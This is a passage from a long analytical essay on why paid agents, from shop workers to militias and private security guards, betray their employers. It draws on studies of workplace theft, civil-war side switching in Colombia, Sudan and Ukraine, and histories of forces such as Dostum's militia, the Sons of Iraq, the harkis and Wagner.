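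Niehaus and Sukhtankar could separate the wage rise's direct effect on theft from the "golden goose effect", in which officials steal less now to protect what they expect to gain later. They could do this because about 30 percent of the projects in their sample paid by output, at rates that did not change. The higher daily wage gave officials no direct reason to steal more on those projects, so a change in theft there could reflect expected future gains. Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that the golden goose effect reduced the wage rise's total impact on theft by roughly 64 percent. However, some projects paid by the day because their work was too hard to measure for payment by output, and that difference might itself affect how officials steal.

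This is unusually direct evidence that expected future income restrains people now, even when that income is stolen. It also supports the prediction that betrayal becomes more likely near the end of a contract. *Corruption Dynamics* notes that a temporary wage rise would have only the immediate effect of encouraging theft. A contractor who leaks a few files a month likewise has a reason to be careful while he expects the work to continue, but one who can sell everything at once may not need the future income.

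### Monitoring

A restaurant server can steal in small ways many times a week, and each sale leaves a record that software can search for suspicious patterns. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that introduced such software at different times. They compared changes at restaurants that had adopted it with changes at those that had not yet. After adoption, theft fell and productivity rose. Revenue increased by about 7 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*.

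Most of the improvement came from workers changing their behaviour rather than from thieves leaving. Many people who had been stealing could evidently work honestly when they thought someone might notice. This counts against the idea that a workforce divides neatly into honest people and thieves, whom an employer could identify before hiring.

The firms did not introduce the software at random, although Pierce and colleagues considered the timing at individual restaurants plausibly unrelated to other causes of theft. The 7 percent figure includes extra sales by staff who worked harder, so it does not measure theft prevented. Such software is best at finding repeated acts, and a contractor who copies one valuable file he is allowed to open leaves far less of a pattern.

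Colleagues can also discourage theft. The Journalist's Resource reports that employees in the convenience stores were less likely to steal cash when co-workers were present, although the effect was weaker for stock. Contractors who work alone from home have no colleagues nearby to notice what they copy.

### From petty theft to valuable secrets

These studies find fairly consistently that unfair treatment and a low risk of detection encourage dishonesty, but their findings on higher pay are mixed. Even the consistent findings may not apply to a contractor who could sell a secret for millions.

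CU Times' *Turning to ethics to prevent employee theft* (2002) describes a later experiment by Greenberg in which 270 customer service employees could take $2 in pennies from a bowl as payment for staying late to complete a survey. Those with a less developed sense of morality were more likely to take extra, but only up to 10 cents. Workers also stole less when they believed the money belonged to their manager. People who would take a few coins from a company, and tell themselves it owed them the money, might be horrified by an offer from a foreign intelligence service, and a life-changing sum might tempt others who would never bother to steal coins.

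The financial incentives also differ in scale from those in retail. A raise of $1 an hour is worth about $2,000 a year to a full-time worker. With the discounting and the 0.4 chance of detection from the earlier example, it would add $7,200 to the lowest offer at which betrayal would be profitable. That is a lot compared with what a shop assistant can steal in a day, but trivial next to an offer of $1 million. Chen expected the retail findings to apply where "the payoffs from stealing are not disproportionately high" relative to the possible wage premium.

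Serious betrayal is also too rare for experiments of this size to detect an effect on it. Suppose fairer treatment would halve the share of contractors who betray a client, from two in 1,000 to one. A researcher would need about 23,500 contractors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and Greenberg's three plants had fewer than 200 workers in total.

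Researchers cannot give people real secrets to sell and expose them to real prison sentences. The MITRE test with imitation recruiting messages came closer than most studies to the situation a spy's target faces, but it measured how many employees reported the approach, not how many would have accepted it.

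## Statistical studies of side switching in civil wars

Serious betrayal is too rare for most experiments to capture, but civil wars provide many cases. Armed groups openly change allies, and individual fighters switch sides, surrender or desert. Political scientists have compiled records of both and looked for what distinguishes those who left from those who stayed.

### Counting groups and counting fighters

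When an armed group changes sides, its commander has usually made the decision. He can bargain with both sides because he brings men and weapons, and he may switch for something his men will never share, such as a post in a ministry. A fighter who leaves alone has little to offer except his labour and what he knows. Researchers who don't separate group and individual decisions can go badly wrong. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues, 2015) explains that when Colombia's right-wing paramilitaries disbanded between 2003 and 2006, their commanders decided when to hand over weapons and soldiers. A count of everyone who laid down arms would wrongly treat the ordinary soldiers as having chosen to do so.

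*Capturing group alignments* (2020) has the broadest count of groups. Its dataset covers all major armed groups in civil wars between 1989 and 2007, classifies each as fighting with the government, fighting against it or having no relationship with it, and records when that changed. More than 25 percent of the groups changed alignment. This includes more than side switching, because a militia that stops working with the government without joining the rebels also counts. The figure is the share of groups that changed alignment at any point in the period. If the groups lasted eight years on average and ran the same risk each year, it would amount to about 3.5 percent a year.

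In that research, 49 percent of defections were from the rebels to the government and 31 percent were in the opposite direction, according to Voller (2024), in *Progovernment militias, identity leadership, and ethnic defection*. These shares can't show whether governments' allies were more loyal than rebels, because they don't account for how many groups each side had to begin with.

### Why groups switch

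Otto (2018), in *The Grass Is Always Greener?*, used data about armed groups from the same years to test whether incentive and capacity explain side switching. On incentive, she expected groups to switch more often when the state was weak and when many other groups were fighting on the same side, presumably because a crowded side leaves less money and influence for each. Switching also takes capacity, since a commander has to bring his men along, and Otto expected groups that had split off from a larger one to manage this better because they are more united. Her results supported both explanations.

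The finding on capacity makes it harder to infer that a loyal group is content. A group may stay with its paymaster because it is satisfied, or because its members can't agree to leave.

The finding on weak states fits the prediction that betrayal rises when the client weakens, but it is not a clean test because Otto studied switches both towards and away from governments. A weak government may lose allies who expect it to fall, but it may also make generous offers to rebels because it badly needs allies. Both would raise the number of switches, but only the first is betrayal of a weakening client.

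Armed groups in Sudan have switched sides many times. Seymour (2014), in *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars*, concludes that in weak states, where groups face few obstacles to switching, they defect for material gain or to get military support in local struggles. Pay alone may therefore not secure a commander's loyalty. If he is at war with a neighbouring clan, he may want ammunition and air support more than salaries, and may join whichever side his neighbour has not joined. Both motives appear in Sudan's current war, in which two senior commanders of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces recently went over to the army. ACLED's *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?* links the defections to infighting, and The New Arab reports that limited spoils have set tribal commanders against one another over land and resources.

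*Side-Switching as State-Building* (Chinchilla and Driscoll, 2024) presents a formal model of how militia commanders bargain over jobs in the security services, and applies it to the volunteer battalions that fought on Ukraine's side in the east of the country. In the model, civilian politicians control these jobs and commanders compete for them. Western aid can increase the number of jobs, but commanders still want to share them with as few rivals as possible.

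Suppose ten equally strong commanders want 60 posts, and six of them together are strong enough to secure the deal. If all ten join the state, each gets six posts, but if only six join, each gets ten. The six therefore have a reason to keep the rest out. If aid pays for another 60 posts, each insider gets 20, but would get only 12 if everyone were admitted, so the six still gain by excluding the others. The four outsiders do best by staying independent. Chinchilla and Driscoll call this outcome a partial incorporation equilibrium. It implies that a client with a bigger budget may still fail to win over every armed group, because the groups already on the payroll would lose if others joined.

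They chose Ukraine as a hard case because most accounts of that war stress ideology and ethnicity. Their evidence, which includes data on which battalions joined the state and a survey of 64 battalion members, suggests that competition over jobs and money mattered to commanders. But a commander who wants a post for the income would often behave like one who wants it to keep his unit supplied. Staying outside the state is also very different from fighting for its enemy, so the model better explains why commanders sell their loyalty than why they betray it.

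### Colombian guerrillas who crossed over

The best evidence on individuals comes from Colombia, where the left-wing FARC and ELN guerrillas fought the army and the paramilitaries. The FARC paid its rank and file no wages, while the paramilitaries paid salaries and let their men loot.

In 2008 a Colombian research organisation, Fundación Ideas para la Paz, surveyed 1,485 former fighters drawn at random from the government's reintegration programme. Oppenheim and colleagues analysed the 582 who had started out as guerrillas. Of these, 506 had surrendered individually, 27 had joined the paramilitaries and 49 had been captured by the army. Nobody could survey guerrillas who were still fighting, so the researchers used the captured fighters to represent loyal ones, assuming that capture is largely bad luck. The captured fighters had received military training about as often as the others and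 had operated in similar areas, which makes the assumption more plausible. It could still be wrong if, for example, committed fighters took more risks and the army caught them more often.

About 17 percent of survey respondents named economic need as their main reason for joining, and 14 percent named belief in the group's ideology. The table compares fighters with each of these motives to those who gave any other reason. A figure above 1 means that fighters with that motive were more likely than the others to have left in that way rather than being captured.

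| Main reason for joining | Switched to the paramilitaries | Surrendered to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Economic need | 3.8 | 1.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Ideology | 0.17 | 0.83 (not statistically significant) |

A ratio of 3.8 means that if there were five switchers for every ten captured fighters among those who joined for other reasons, there would be 19 for every ten among those who joined from need. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only 27 switchers. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.02 to 14, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The estimate for ideology is more precise, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.55.

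The second column does not fit easily with a simple theory of greed. Guerrillas who surrendered received government benefits in exchange for information, so many of them literally sold secrets. Yet the study found no clear sign that those who had joined out of need were more likely to take this deal. Perhaps the benefits were too small to tempt them, or danger and exhaustion drove people out whatever their reasons for joining.

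Oppenheim and colleagues also report that ideologues were more likely to surrender or switch sides if their unit took goods by force from peasants, whom the guerrillas claimed to defend. This is a plausible account of how conviction can turn into betrayal, but the estimated ratios are about 41,000 for surrender and 171,000 for switching, and ratios that large usually mean that some combination of answers has almost nobody in it. Only 6.5 percent of the sample reported such robberies, so if motive and robbery were unrelated, about five of the 582 people would have been ideologues in units that robbed peasants. The finding that political training made needy recruits less likely to leave has the same weakness, because nearly everyone had received some training.

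The survey asked fighters how besieged by the armed forces they had felt, which allows a rough test of whether fighters leave a losing side. Ideologues who felt more besieged were less likely to switch. For those who had joined out of need, the relevant estimate was close to zero and not statistically significant, although Oppenheim and colleagues see a rise in switching when they plot the results across levels of pressure. Feeling besieged also combines personal danger with the prospect of defeat, and the two might have different effects.

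Unlike disloyal contractors, who are already paid, the Colombian switchers left a group that paid nothing for one that paid wages, so their behaviour shows how a salary attracts unpaid people. The survey also included some paramilitaries who had given up a wage to join the FARC, but Oppenheim and colleagues excluded them to avoid selection bias. Those paramilitaries would reveal the most about why paid fighters betray a paymaster.

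Weak evidence suggests that the paid force held together. Fewer than 4 percent of the paramilitaries in the programme had left individually before their commanders made a deal. But the law offered paramilitaries no amnesty until 2002, so they had less to gain than guerrillas by surrendering, and the figure omits deserters who never joined the programme.

### Wages as a reason to join

In *Joining the Counterinsurgency*, Eastin and Zech (2019) surveyed and interviewed active members of a pro-government militia in the Philippines. Poverty and unemployment were key reasons for enlisting, and a steady paycheck was the biggest attraction.

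Such a recruit has a lot to lose even on a low wage, because the alternative may be no wage at all. Eastin and Zech point out that a government relying on cheap, poor recruits has less reason to reduce poverty. The recruit's dependence on his wage also makes him vulnerable to anyone who offers slightly more.

The Philippine study cannot show which effect is stronger. All its respondents were still serving, so it has no defectors to compare them with, and people's reasons for taking a job may differ from their reasons for staying in it.

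### Whether a militia can create its own loyalty

Voller argues that service itself can change what fighters want. His main case is the South Lebanon Army, a militia that Israel armed, paid and led while it controlled part of southern Lebanon until 2000. Christian officers founded it, but by the late 1980s most of its ordinary soldiers were Shia, a community with no historical ties to Israel.

In Voller's account, a few people defect out of fear or local rivalry, and the client organises them into a militia. The client's officers give the recruits uniforms, weapons and a flattering story about who they are. Israeli officers, for example, held parades in Shia villages, trained young men on old Sherman tanks and encouraged recruits to see themselves as defenders of their homes. Fighting their former side separates the recruits from it further, and the group's new standing attracts others.

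He supports this by comparing pay. SLA salaries were modest, and recruits sometimes protested about them. Hezbollah, the Shia movement fighting Israel, could offer similar money, and it harassed the families of Shia who joined the SLA and assassinated some of the men. Voller reasons that money therefore can't explain why Shia kept enlisting.

But Israel offered more than a salary. Recruits' relatives could get permits to work in Israel, and SLA commanders sometimes released a prisoner only if a family member enlisted. Enlisting also did not guarantee loyalty, and Voller acknowledges that some recruits defected when it suited them. To show that identity outlasts material motives, researchers would have to observe what fighters do after the money and protection stop, but the SLA did not survive the end of Israel's occupation.

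Voller's *Militias as a tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection* uses captured Iraqi files and South Sudanese records to study militias that governments raised from the rebels' own communities. It shows that these militias may have little loyalty to the governments that raised them. In northern Iraq, Kurdish militiamen gave their weapons to the insurgents and lent them identity cards so the insurgents could travel safely. Some commanders sheltered army deserters for a bribe. In southern Sudan, during the war of 1955 to 1972, militia leaders passed government equipment to the rebels, either for money or out of solidarity.

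Both governments knew about this but kept the militias because they divided the rebels' communities. Those divisions also tied the militias to the state. After Baghdad made peace with the main Kurdish party in 1970, Kurdish nationalists burned the property of tribal leaders who had served the government, and in 1971 some of those leaders petitioned Baghdad, complaining that their loyalty had earned them enemies. People in that position may stay with a client that pays badly because the other side would kill them.

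Ethnicity predicted loyalty poorly in these wars. Sudanese officials labelled whole peoples "treacherous" or "peaceful and loyal", but some members of the groups they armed, such as the Toposa and the Murle, joined the rebels. Voller did not compare these forces with militias from the rulers' own ethnic group, so his evidence does not show whether sharing the rulers' ethnicity makes a militia more reliable.

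### Separating payment from everything else

Payment, protection, ethnicity and the odds of winning tend to change together. When a state weakens, salaries arrive late, the army can no longer defend its allies' villages and victory looks less likely. An ally who leaves then may do so for any of these reasons. Ethnic ties also influence whom a government pays and whom the rebels will forgive.

Better records of pay would help researchers study side switching. The Colombian survey recorded why people joined, but the analysis had no measure of what the paramilitaries had offered each person, which Oppenheim and colleagues list as a subject for future research. They also lacked detailed data on when people switched, so they could not check whether defections followed a missed payday or a lost battle.

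Even complete payroll records could mislead researchers, because clients choose whom to pay. Suppose a government gives a bonus to 100 militias it distrusts and nothing extra to 100 it trusts. Without the bonus, 40 of the distrusted militias would have switched sides, but with it only 30 do. Ten of the trusted militias switch. A researcher would see that militias with the bonus defected three times as often as the others, even though the bonus had reduced defections among those that received it by a quarter.

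The numbers therefore support only the claim that guerrillas who joined an unpaid force out of need were probably more likely than others to switch to one that paid. They are not enough to estimate how many defections a raise would prevent or a missed payday would cause. A better test would need a change in pay unrelated to the war, such as a banking failure that delayed wages in some districts but not in others with similar militias and fighting.

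## Histories of paid forces whose incentives changed

Histories of individual forces can't replace such a test, because pay rarely changed without other conditions changing too. But they supply the dates that the Colombian survey lacked. Those dates help show whether a force turned when its money stopped, when it lost protection, when its commander lost standing or when its side began to lose.

The broadest comparison is *Locals Rule* (Long, Pezard and colleagues, 2012), in which RAND, an American research organisation, studied local forces in eight counterinsurgencies. It found that such forces can do a lot to defeat an insurgency but are very hard to manage. The US special operations task force in Afghanistan, which relied on village police, sponsored the study.

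### Dostum's militia in Afghanistan

Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek former army officer, started with a small militia that guarded gas fields in northern Afghanistan for the communist government in Kabul. The militia grew into the army's 53rd Division, which was known as the army's most reliable unit. But its members refused to wear army uniforms, and RAND writes that they were loyal to Dostum, not to the state.

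Kabul paid the militias with Soviet money. In 1987 a militiaman earned twice as much as an enlisted soldier. By 1990, Soviet aid was an estimated $300 million or more a month, and President Najibullah used some of it to buy the support or neutrality of armed groups. He also stationed loyal national units near the regional militias to watch them.

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop supplying their Afghan clients by the end of the year. According to UCDP's *Junbish-i Milli-yi Islami*, an entry in Uppsala University's database of armed conflicts, the Afghan government suspected its militias of claiming wages for recruits who did not exist, and indicated that it would pay fewer salaries. The militias revolted after the government ordered General Mumin, who had been diverting extra resources to them, to give up command of the garrison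 at Hairatan, where the weapons were stored.

RAND dates Dostum's defection to March 1992, about three months after the aid ended. Within weeks, insurgents reinforced by his men reached Bagram air base, north of Kabul. In mid-April, Najibullah's own party forced him to resign.

RAND concludes that the loyalty of such forces is "only rented and ends along with payment". The timing of Dostum's defection fits, but losing Soviet aid also made the government more likely to lose the war, so he may simply have been joining the likely winner. Events in 1989 help to separate these explanations. When the last Soviet combat troops left that February, observers widely expected Najibullah to fall within months, if not weeks. Militias that followed the likely winner should have left then, but Dostum's and others grew while the money kept coming. The comparison is imperfect because the government soon improved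 its prospects by holding Jalalabad, and Soviet aid included missiles and air support as well as cash.

Another explanation is ethnic. *Militarization of Ethnicity* points out that Najibullah replaced a Tajik commander with a Pashtun just as the northern militias, most of them non-Pashtun, were demanding extra pay. Dostum and two mainly Tajik insurgent groups had formed an anti-Pashtun alliance in the north weeks before Najibullah agreed to step down. However, Giustozzi (2005), in *The ethnicisation of an Afghan faction*, argues that Dostum's faction did not start with an ethnic agenda and only gradually came to use ethnicity to win political legitimacy.

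Noria Research's *The Militia System in Kunduz* instead stresses the militias' growing autonomy from Kabul. That autonomy explains how Dostum could take an entire army with him, but it had been growing for some time, so the loss of money better explains why he left when he did. The planned salary cut may also have hurt commanders more than their men, since a commander can list soldiers who don't exist and keep their wages.

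Kabul had been paying for its arrangement with Dostum, and when the arrangement ended, his men followed him. The force held together without Kabul's payroll, and by 1993 it had more than 100,000 men and dominated the area around Mazar-i-Sharif.

### The Sons of Iraq

The Sons of Iraq changed paymasters rather than suddenly losing their pay. In June 2007, American commanders began hiring former insurgents and their passive supporters to guard checkpoints, buildings and neighbourhoods. *Sons of Iraq Program* (2011), an audit by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), found that the United States had spent about $370 million on 779 agreements.

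*The Enemy of my Enemy is my Friend* (Clayton and Thomson, 2014) reports that the force had over 100,000 men at its peak in 2008, each earning $300 a month. SIGIR's figures suggest that pay varied. One agreement provided $331,200 for 345 men over four months, or $240 per man per month, while another unit's monthly payroll came to about $115 per man.

The men often did not receive even that. American units commonly gave the cash to a local leader to distribute, and in 35 of the 98 project files that SIGIR reviewed, they routinely paid the full estimated amount. When one brigade made each man sign for his wages, only 454 of the 545 on its register signed. Several commanders said that leaders kept part of the pay, and one thought some of the money probably went to insurgents as protection payments. As in the subcontracting example, the men had less to lose by being disloyal than the client's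 spending suggested.

The first of these groups turned against the insurgency before the programme existed, so wages can't explain why they did. Clayton and Thomson date the shift in Anbar province to late 2005 and attribute it mainly to tribal leaders' sense that they were losing power to al-Qaeda. According to RAND, al-Qaeda had also taken over the tribes' smuggling and black-market business. Tribal resistance lasted only where American forces backed it. Al-Qaeda drove one early tribal force out of the town of Al Qaim in September 2005 and killed leaders of another group in early 2006.

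This sequence fits the argument of an essay on insurgent defectors published by Good Authority, a political science website. Deadly feuds between insurgent factions can push one of them towards the state, which then exploits a split it did not cause. Protection and local power therefore explain the first defections better than pay does. Pay may explain why the force later grew so quickly, particularly around Baghdad, where American units left most of the hiring to local leaders.

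In October 2008, the Iraqi government began taking over the force, starting with 51,135 men in Baghdad, and by April 2009 it controlled the whole force. The government promised jobs to all 95,120 registered members, a fifth of them in the security forces and the rest in other ministries. By December 2010 it had offered jobs to only 39,224, and it had made no offers since November 2009. American officials attributed the delay to security concerns during an election and the long negotiations over a new government.

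The table uses SIGIR's figures for the six provinces with the most members. The last column shows how many payrolls the Iraqi government paid on time between October 2008 and December 2010.

| Province | Members | Moved into government jobs | Payrolls on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad | 50,425 | 37,280 | 8 of 27 |
| Salah al-Din | 10,051 | 1,481 | 10 of 21 |
| Kirkuk (Tameem) | 8,811 | 0 | 11 of 22 |
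| Diyala | 8,688 | 463 | 9 of 24 |
| Babylon | 7,342 | 0 | 9 of 23 |
| Anbar | 4,044 | 0 | 7 of 22 |

The government paid on time 42 percent of the time across the nine provinces. In June 2010, about 20 months after the handover began, American forces received reports that men in Anbar and Kirkuk were leaving their checkpoints because of late pay. Late pay alone doesn't explain where this happened, since Kirkuk had a better payment record than Baghdad. Neither Kirkuk nor Anbar had received any of the promised jobs, which suggests that job prospects mattered too. But Anbar is a special case because many of its tribal fighters had joined the police before the programme began.

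Status was another grievance. Many of the jobs were menial, and one ministry official heard that the men disliked "pushing brooms" and wanted work that involved carrying weapons and giving orders.

There is very little evidence on how many returned to the insurgency. American officials had anecdotal reports that small numbers were joining insurgents, which leaders of the Sons of Iraq denied. Another 1,717 men, or just under 2 percent, had left the programme, but they may have found other work or gone home. Men could also help insurgents while staying on the payroll. The audit's figures end in December 2010, so they don't cover what the men did after American troops, their original paymaster, left Iraq a year later.

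If late pay were enough to turn such a force, signs of mass defection should have appeared by then. The men may have stayed partly because leaving would have meant losing their back pay, and partly because they hoped for a promised job. Fear of al-Qaeda is a rival explanation. In the spring of 2008, insurgents were attacking the Sons of Iraq about 100 times a month and killing about 75 of them, so going back to the insurgency would have been dangerous. Relying on the government for protection was also risky. RAND reports that the authorities arrested roughly 40 of about 800 leaders in 2009, and without an amnesty for past crimes almost all of the others could expect the same.

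RAND thought the transition had gone better than many expected, partly because Iraq used its oil revenue to keep paying the men. But SIGIR questioned whether the government could maintain its reconciliation with them.

### The harkis and other French auxiliaries in Algeria

France had already tested the loyalty of paid local forces during the Algerian war of 1954 to 1962, against the National Liberation Front (FLN). The harkis, its largest auxiliary force, numbered about 60,000 in 1960 and 1961. Most were poor young men from the countryside, and the French army hired them for very short terms. They earned more than regular soldiers but had to buy their own food.

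RAND cites historians who think poverty was the main reason men joined the harkis and that ideology mattered little. But some wanted revenge for FLN violence against their relatives, and some families had one son on each side to protect themselves whichever side won. French officers remained suspicious of the harkis and barred them from using certain weapons and from guarding arms.

Most harkis served under French officers or sergeants. France also armed whole groups under Algerian leaders, with much worse results. About 3,500 of Mohammed Bellounis's men joined the FLN's army after he died in 1958. Another leader, Belhadj Djilali, had told his 1,400 men that they were working for the FLN. When they learned that they were working for France, they killed him and joined the FLN's army with an estimated 3,500 weapons. In Operation Oiseau Bleu, a French-organised unit went over to the insurgents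 after receiving 300 rifles and submachine guns.

These groups changed sides for different reasons. Bellounis's men had lost the leader who tied them to France, while Djilali's had never knowingly agreed to serve it. In both cases, the men could leave together and take their weapons.

Recorded desertions were rare among local forces as a whole, falling from 1.57 per thousand in 1956 to 0.34 in 1960 before rising to 0.45 in 1961. If these are yearly rates, only about 34 of some 100,000 auxiliaries deserted in 1960, which seems very few for a war of this kind. RAND warns that desertions may have been underreported. But some recorded deserters may simply have quit, which harkis were in theory free to do at any time.

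The harkis' prospects worsened in 1961, as it became clear that France would negotiate its way out of the war. Their neighbours threatened them more often, and the number of desertions with arms doubled between mid-1960 and mid-1961. After the Evian Accords brought a ceasefire in March 1962, about 1,100 members of the local forces deserted, roughly 2 to 3 percent of the harkis and rural guards serving early that year.

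Most harkis did not turn on the French when France was about to leave, although the theory of paid loyalty would predict widespread betrayal. When France let them choose between joining the regular army and returning to civilian life with compensation, about 21,000, or 81 percent, chose civilian life.

The FLN's promise of no reprisals partly explains this. A harki who believed it could take the money and leave without betraying anyone. France also ordered all its local forces to disarm in April, which left them with little to take to the other side.

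In contrast, a unit that stayed armed defected to the FLN's army with 22,600 weapons. This was the temporary "Force of Order", into which France had put its mobile police auxiliaries in April, along with gendarmes and Algerian conscripts. Algeria had become independent by the time the unit defected three months later, so the men were joining the new state's army, and it's debatable whether that counts as betrayal.

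Personal ties are a rival explanation for the harkis' loyalty. Some rural guards were so attached to their French officer that they resigned as a group when he left, although others killed their officer and deserted. RAND notes that harkis did especially well in elite units whose commanders had personally chosen, properly trained and properly equipped them.

France did little to protect the harkis who had stayed loyal to it. In May 1962, a minister forbade officers to bring harkis to France on their own initiative, and a government committee confirmed the ban in June, allowing few exceptions. Organised massacres of former harkis began in mid-July. Estimates of the dead and missing range from about 50,000 to 150,000. The military eventually brought between 22,000 and 25,000 Algerians to France, and others escaped by unofficial routes, some with help from officers who defied the policy.

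### Former insurgents on the American payroll in Vietnam

Fewer than 5 percent of the harkis were former insurgents, but they were a particular worry because they tended to desert, often with their weapons. The Commando Georges, an elite unit mostly made up of these men, had considerable success against the insurgents, but in March 1960 the French discovered that some of its members were supplying the enemy with arms, ammunition and uniforms.

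American forces in Vietnam took a similar risk with the Kit Carson Scouts, defectors from the communist forces whom the Marines began hiring in 1966 and Army units later hired too. The scouts guided patrols and pointed out mines, booby traps and hiding places. They earned a good reputation, but praise from the units that employed them is weak evidence of how many rejoined the communist forces.

The scouts' working conditions gave them reasons to stay loyal even without generous pay. A scout worked among American soldiers, who could watch him, and he had no force of his own to lead away. He also needed protection, because his former comrades had reason to punish him as a traitor. The same client provided the money and the protection, so we can't tell from the scouts' loyalty which mattered more.

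The Civilian Irregular Defense Groups, another American-raised force in Vietnam, are closer to the Sons of Iraq. The CIA and US special forces had raised these local units, many of them from highland minorities. RAND calls their transfer to the South Vietnamese government a failure and blames the government's mismanagement for serious mutinies in late 1964. The Americans were still in the country when the units rebelled, so an American departure can't explain the timing. Mistreatment and the minorities' poor relations with the government are more likely causes.

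### Wagner and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

A government that no longer needs or trusts an irregular force has to decide what to do with it. Dasgupta (2009), in *Paramilitary Groups*, lists the options as bribing such groups, absorbing them into the police or army, or disarming them by force. Absorption can be risky even though the fighters keep an income, because their commander may lose his independence. In 2023, the commanders of two large forces fought their own governments during disputes over absorption.

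Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenary company, Wagner, fought for Russia in Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin later said that the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Wagner's fighters received wages, and those recruited from prisons were also promised pardons. On 10 June 2023, the defence ministry ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July, but Prigozhin refused.

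Thirteen days after the order, he accused the ministry of attacking his camps, which it denied, and began a mutiny. His men seized a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. He called off the mutiny the next day under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

The threat to Prigozhin's status best explains this timing. His men could have gone on earning wages under the ministry, but he would have lost control of them. The order would also have cost him a lucrative business, so money is a possible alternative explanation, at least for him. His feud with the military leadership over ammunition and the conduct of the war explains his anger, but it had gone on for months and does not by itself explain why he acted in June. He was not joining the likely winner either, since he demanded the removal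 of Russia's military leaders and did not go over to Ukraine.

In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which grew out of the government's Darfur militias, began fighting the army on 15 April 2023. The two sides had been arguing over a plan to merge them, which the army wanted to complete in about two years and the RSF in ten. As in Wagner's case, the dispute threatened the independence of the force's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, more directly than his men's pay. But Dagalo was also competing with the army chief for control of the country, so the merger dispute may have affected only the timing of a war that would have happened anyway. The RSF also had its own income, including from gold, so the state could not have secured its loyalty just by paying salaries on time.

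## Official inquiries into guards, interpreters and insider attacks

Loyalty to a commander rather than a paymaster can cause trouble even in a guard force of a few dozen men, far smaller than the armies Dagalo and Prigozhin commanded. The best record of this is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010). The committee's investigators reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, including reports that company managers wrote on the day of an incident. By May 2010, more than 26,000 private guards were working in Afghanistan, 90 percent of them under US government contracts or subcontracts.

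### How an airbase got its guards

The committee's main case was Shindand, an airbase in western Afghanistan. In March 2007 the US Air Force hired a construction company, ECC, to work on the base. ECC hired a security company, ArmorGroup, which relied on two local strongmen to supply most of its Afghan guards. ArmorGroup's staff called them Mr. White and Mr. Pink, after characters in the film *Reservoir Dogs*. The American officer stationed next to the base said he had recommended Pink as a contact because local people looking for work kept interrupting his unit's operations.

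Each strongman supplied half of these guards, and ArmorGroup organised the shifts according to which one the men followed. It paid them directly, at $275 a month plus a food allowance, while the lowest-ranking Afghan police officer earned $70. Becker and Stigler would have expected such a premium to make the guards careful not to lose their jobs. Since the strongmen chose who got the jobs, a guard had to please his patron as well as ArmorGroup to keep his. ECC's security manager said men had to give Pink a dollar a day for a job on the base. That would be about $30 a month, or 11 percent of a guard's pay.

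ArmorGroup had promised strict vetting in its proposal, but it could not produce records showing that it had vetted the strongmen's recruits that way. Its team leader said he had given the guards' names to the American officer for background checks and had heard nothing against them. The officer said he never saw a list. The Air Force left checks on the strongmen to ECC and had nobody at the base to oversee the contract. Its contracting officer worked in San Antonio, Texas.

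### Guards who informed on the base

In July 2007, gunmen shot and wounded White. Between nine and twelve armed guards loyal to him tried to leave their posts to take revenge, but the managers talked them into staying. In December, Pink shot White dead in the local bazaar. ArmorGroup's team leader thought Pink wanted all the work at the airfield for himself.

Within weeks, local people reported that Pink was in a nearby village with Taliban fighters, but ArmorGroup kept his men on for more than a month. The company's interpreters and other guards whom Pink had recruited told it that some of the men were sending him details of staff movements and the airfield's security routine, and urging other guards to join him. ArmorGroup then dismissed at least 15 of the men on 19 January 2008. In this case colleagues reported a threat, unlike most of the employees in MITRE's test.

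The informers were still on the payroll, so missed wages can't explain their betrayal. They may have felt loyal to Pink, feared him or expected him to find them their next job. The committee relied mainly on managers and soldiers, who could only guess at the guards' motives.

They also disagreed about Pink's motives. ArmorGroup's team leader thought Pink had drifted towards the Taliban because he no longer had an income. But the first reports of him among Taliban fighters date from when his men were still working at the base, which casts doubt on that explanation. ECC's security manager thought Pink cared about power and extortion, not religion, and compared the feud to Chicago in the 1920s.

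Some of the dismissed guards found work protecting another American-funded site. EODT, a security company with a contract worth nearly $7 million, was recruiting guards for a police training centre at Adraskan, just north of Shindand. When it advertised through local leaders, at least 2,000 men turned up for 350 jobs and fights broke out. EODT then gave several "notables" quotas of guards to supply. On 25 January, less than a week after the dismissals, it hired several of Pink's men.

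These men had listed ArmorGroup on their application forms, but EODT did not ask ArmorGroup about them, even though its site manager was in informal contact with ArmorGroup's team leader. EODT's security manager explained that other security companies were competitors. ArmorGroup's team leader said he had given the US military the names and photographs of the men he dismissed, but EODT's managers said the military never warned them. INSA's argument for sharing information between employers applies here, since a phone call to ArmorGroup might have kept the men out.

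One of the notables, a former mujahideen commander named Said Abdul Wahab Qattili, had sponsored at least six of the former ArmorGroup guards. EODT also borrowed machine guns and rifles from him. Guards at Adraskan told an American contract officer that they received about $100 a month, well below the salaries in the company's records. The officer concluded that Wahab was probably taking a share of their pay.

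### A supplier who hosted the Taliban

The day after White's death, his brother took over as ArmorGroup's supplier of guards. In the summer of 2008 a sister company, ArmorGroup Mine Action, also hired him to protect mine-clearing teams working for the United Nations. It paid him $12,350 a month, including $6,000 for the wages of 20 guards, and paid each guard another $180 directly. A manager later heard that some guards had never received any pay.

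An American sergeant learned from an informant that the brother was giving contract money to Taliban commanders, who used it to buy weapons. The sergeant could do little because he had only one source. On 21 August, American and Afghan troops raided a meeting at the brother's home in the village of Azizabad to capture or kill the Taliban commander Mullah Sadeq. The brother and seven guards on the payroll of the two companies died in the fighting. Troops found anti-tank mines, machine guns, an access badge for a nearby base and sketches of what looked like Shindand airfield. A US Army investigation concluded that some of the enemy fighters were most likely ArmorGroup guards.

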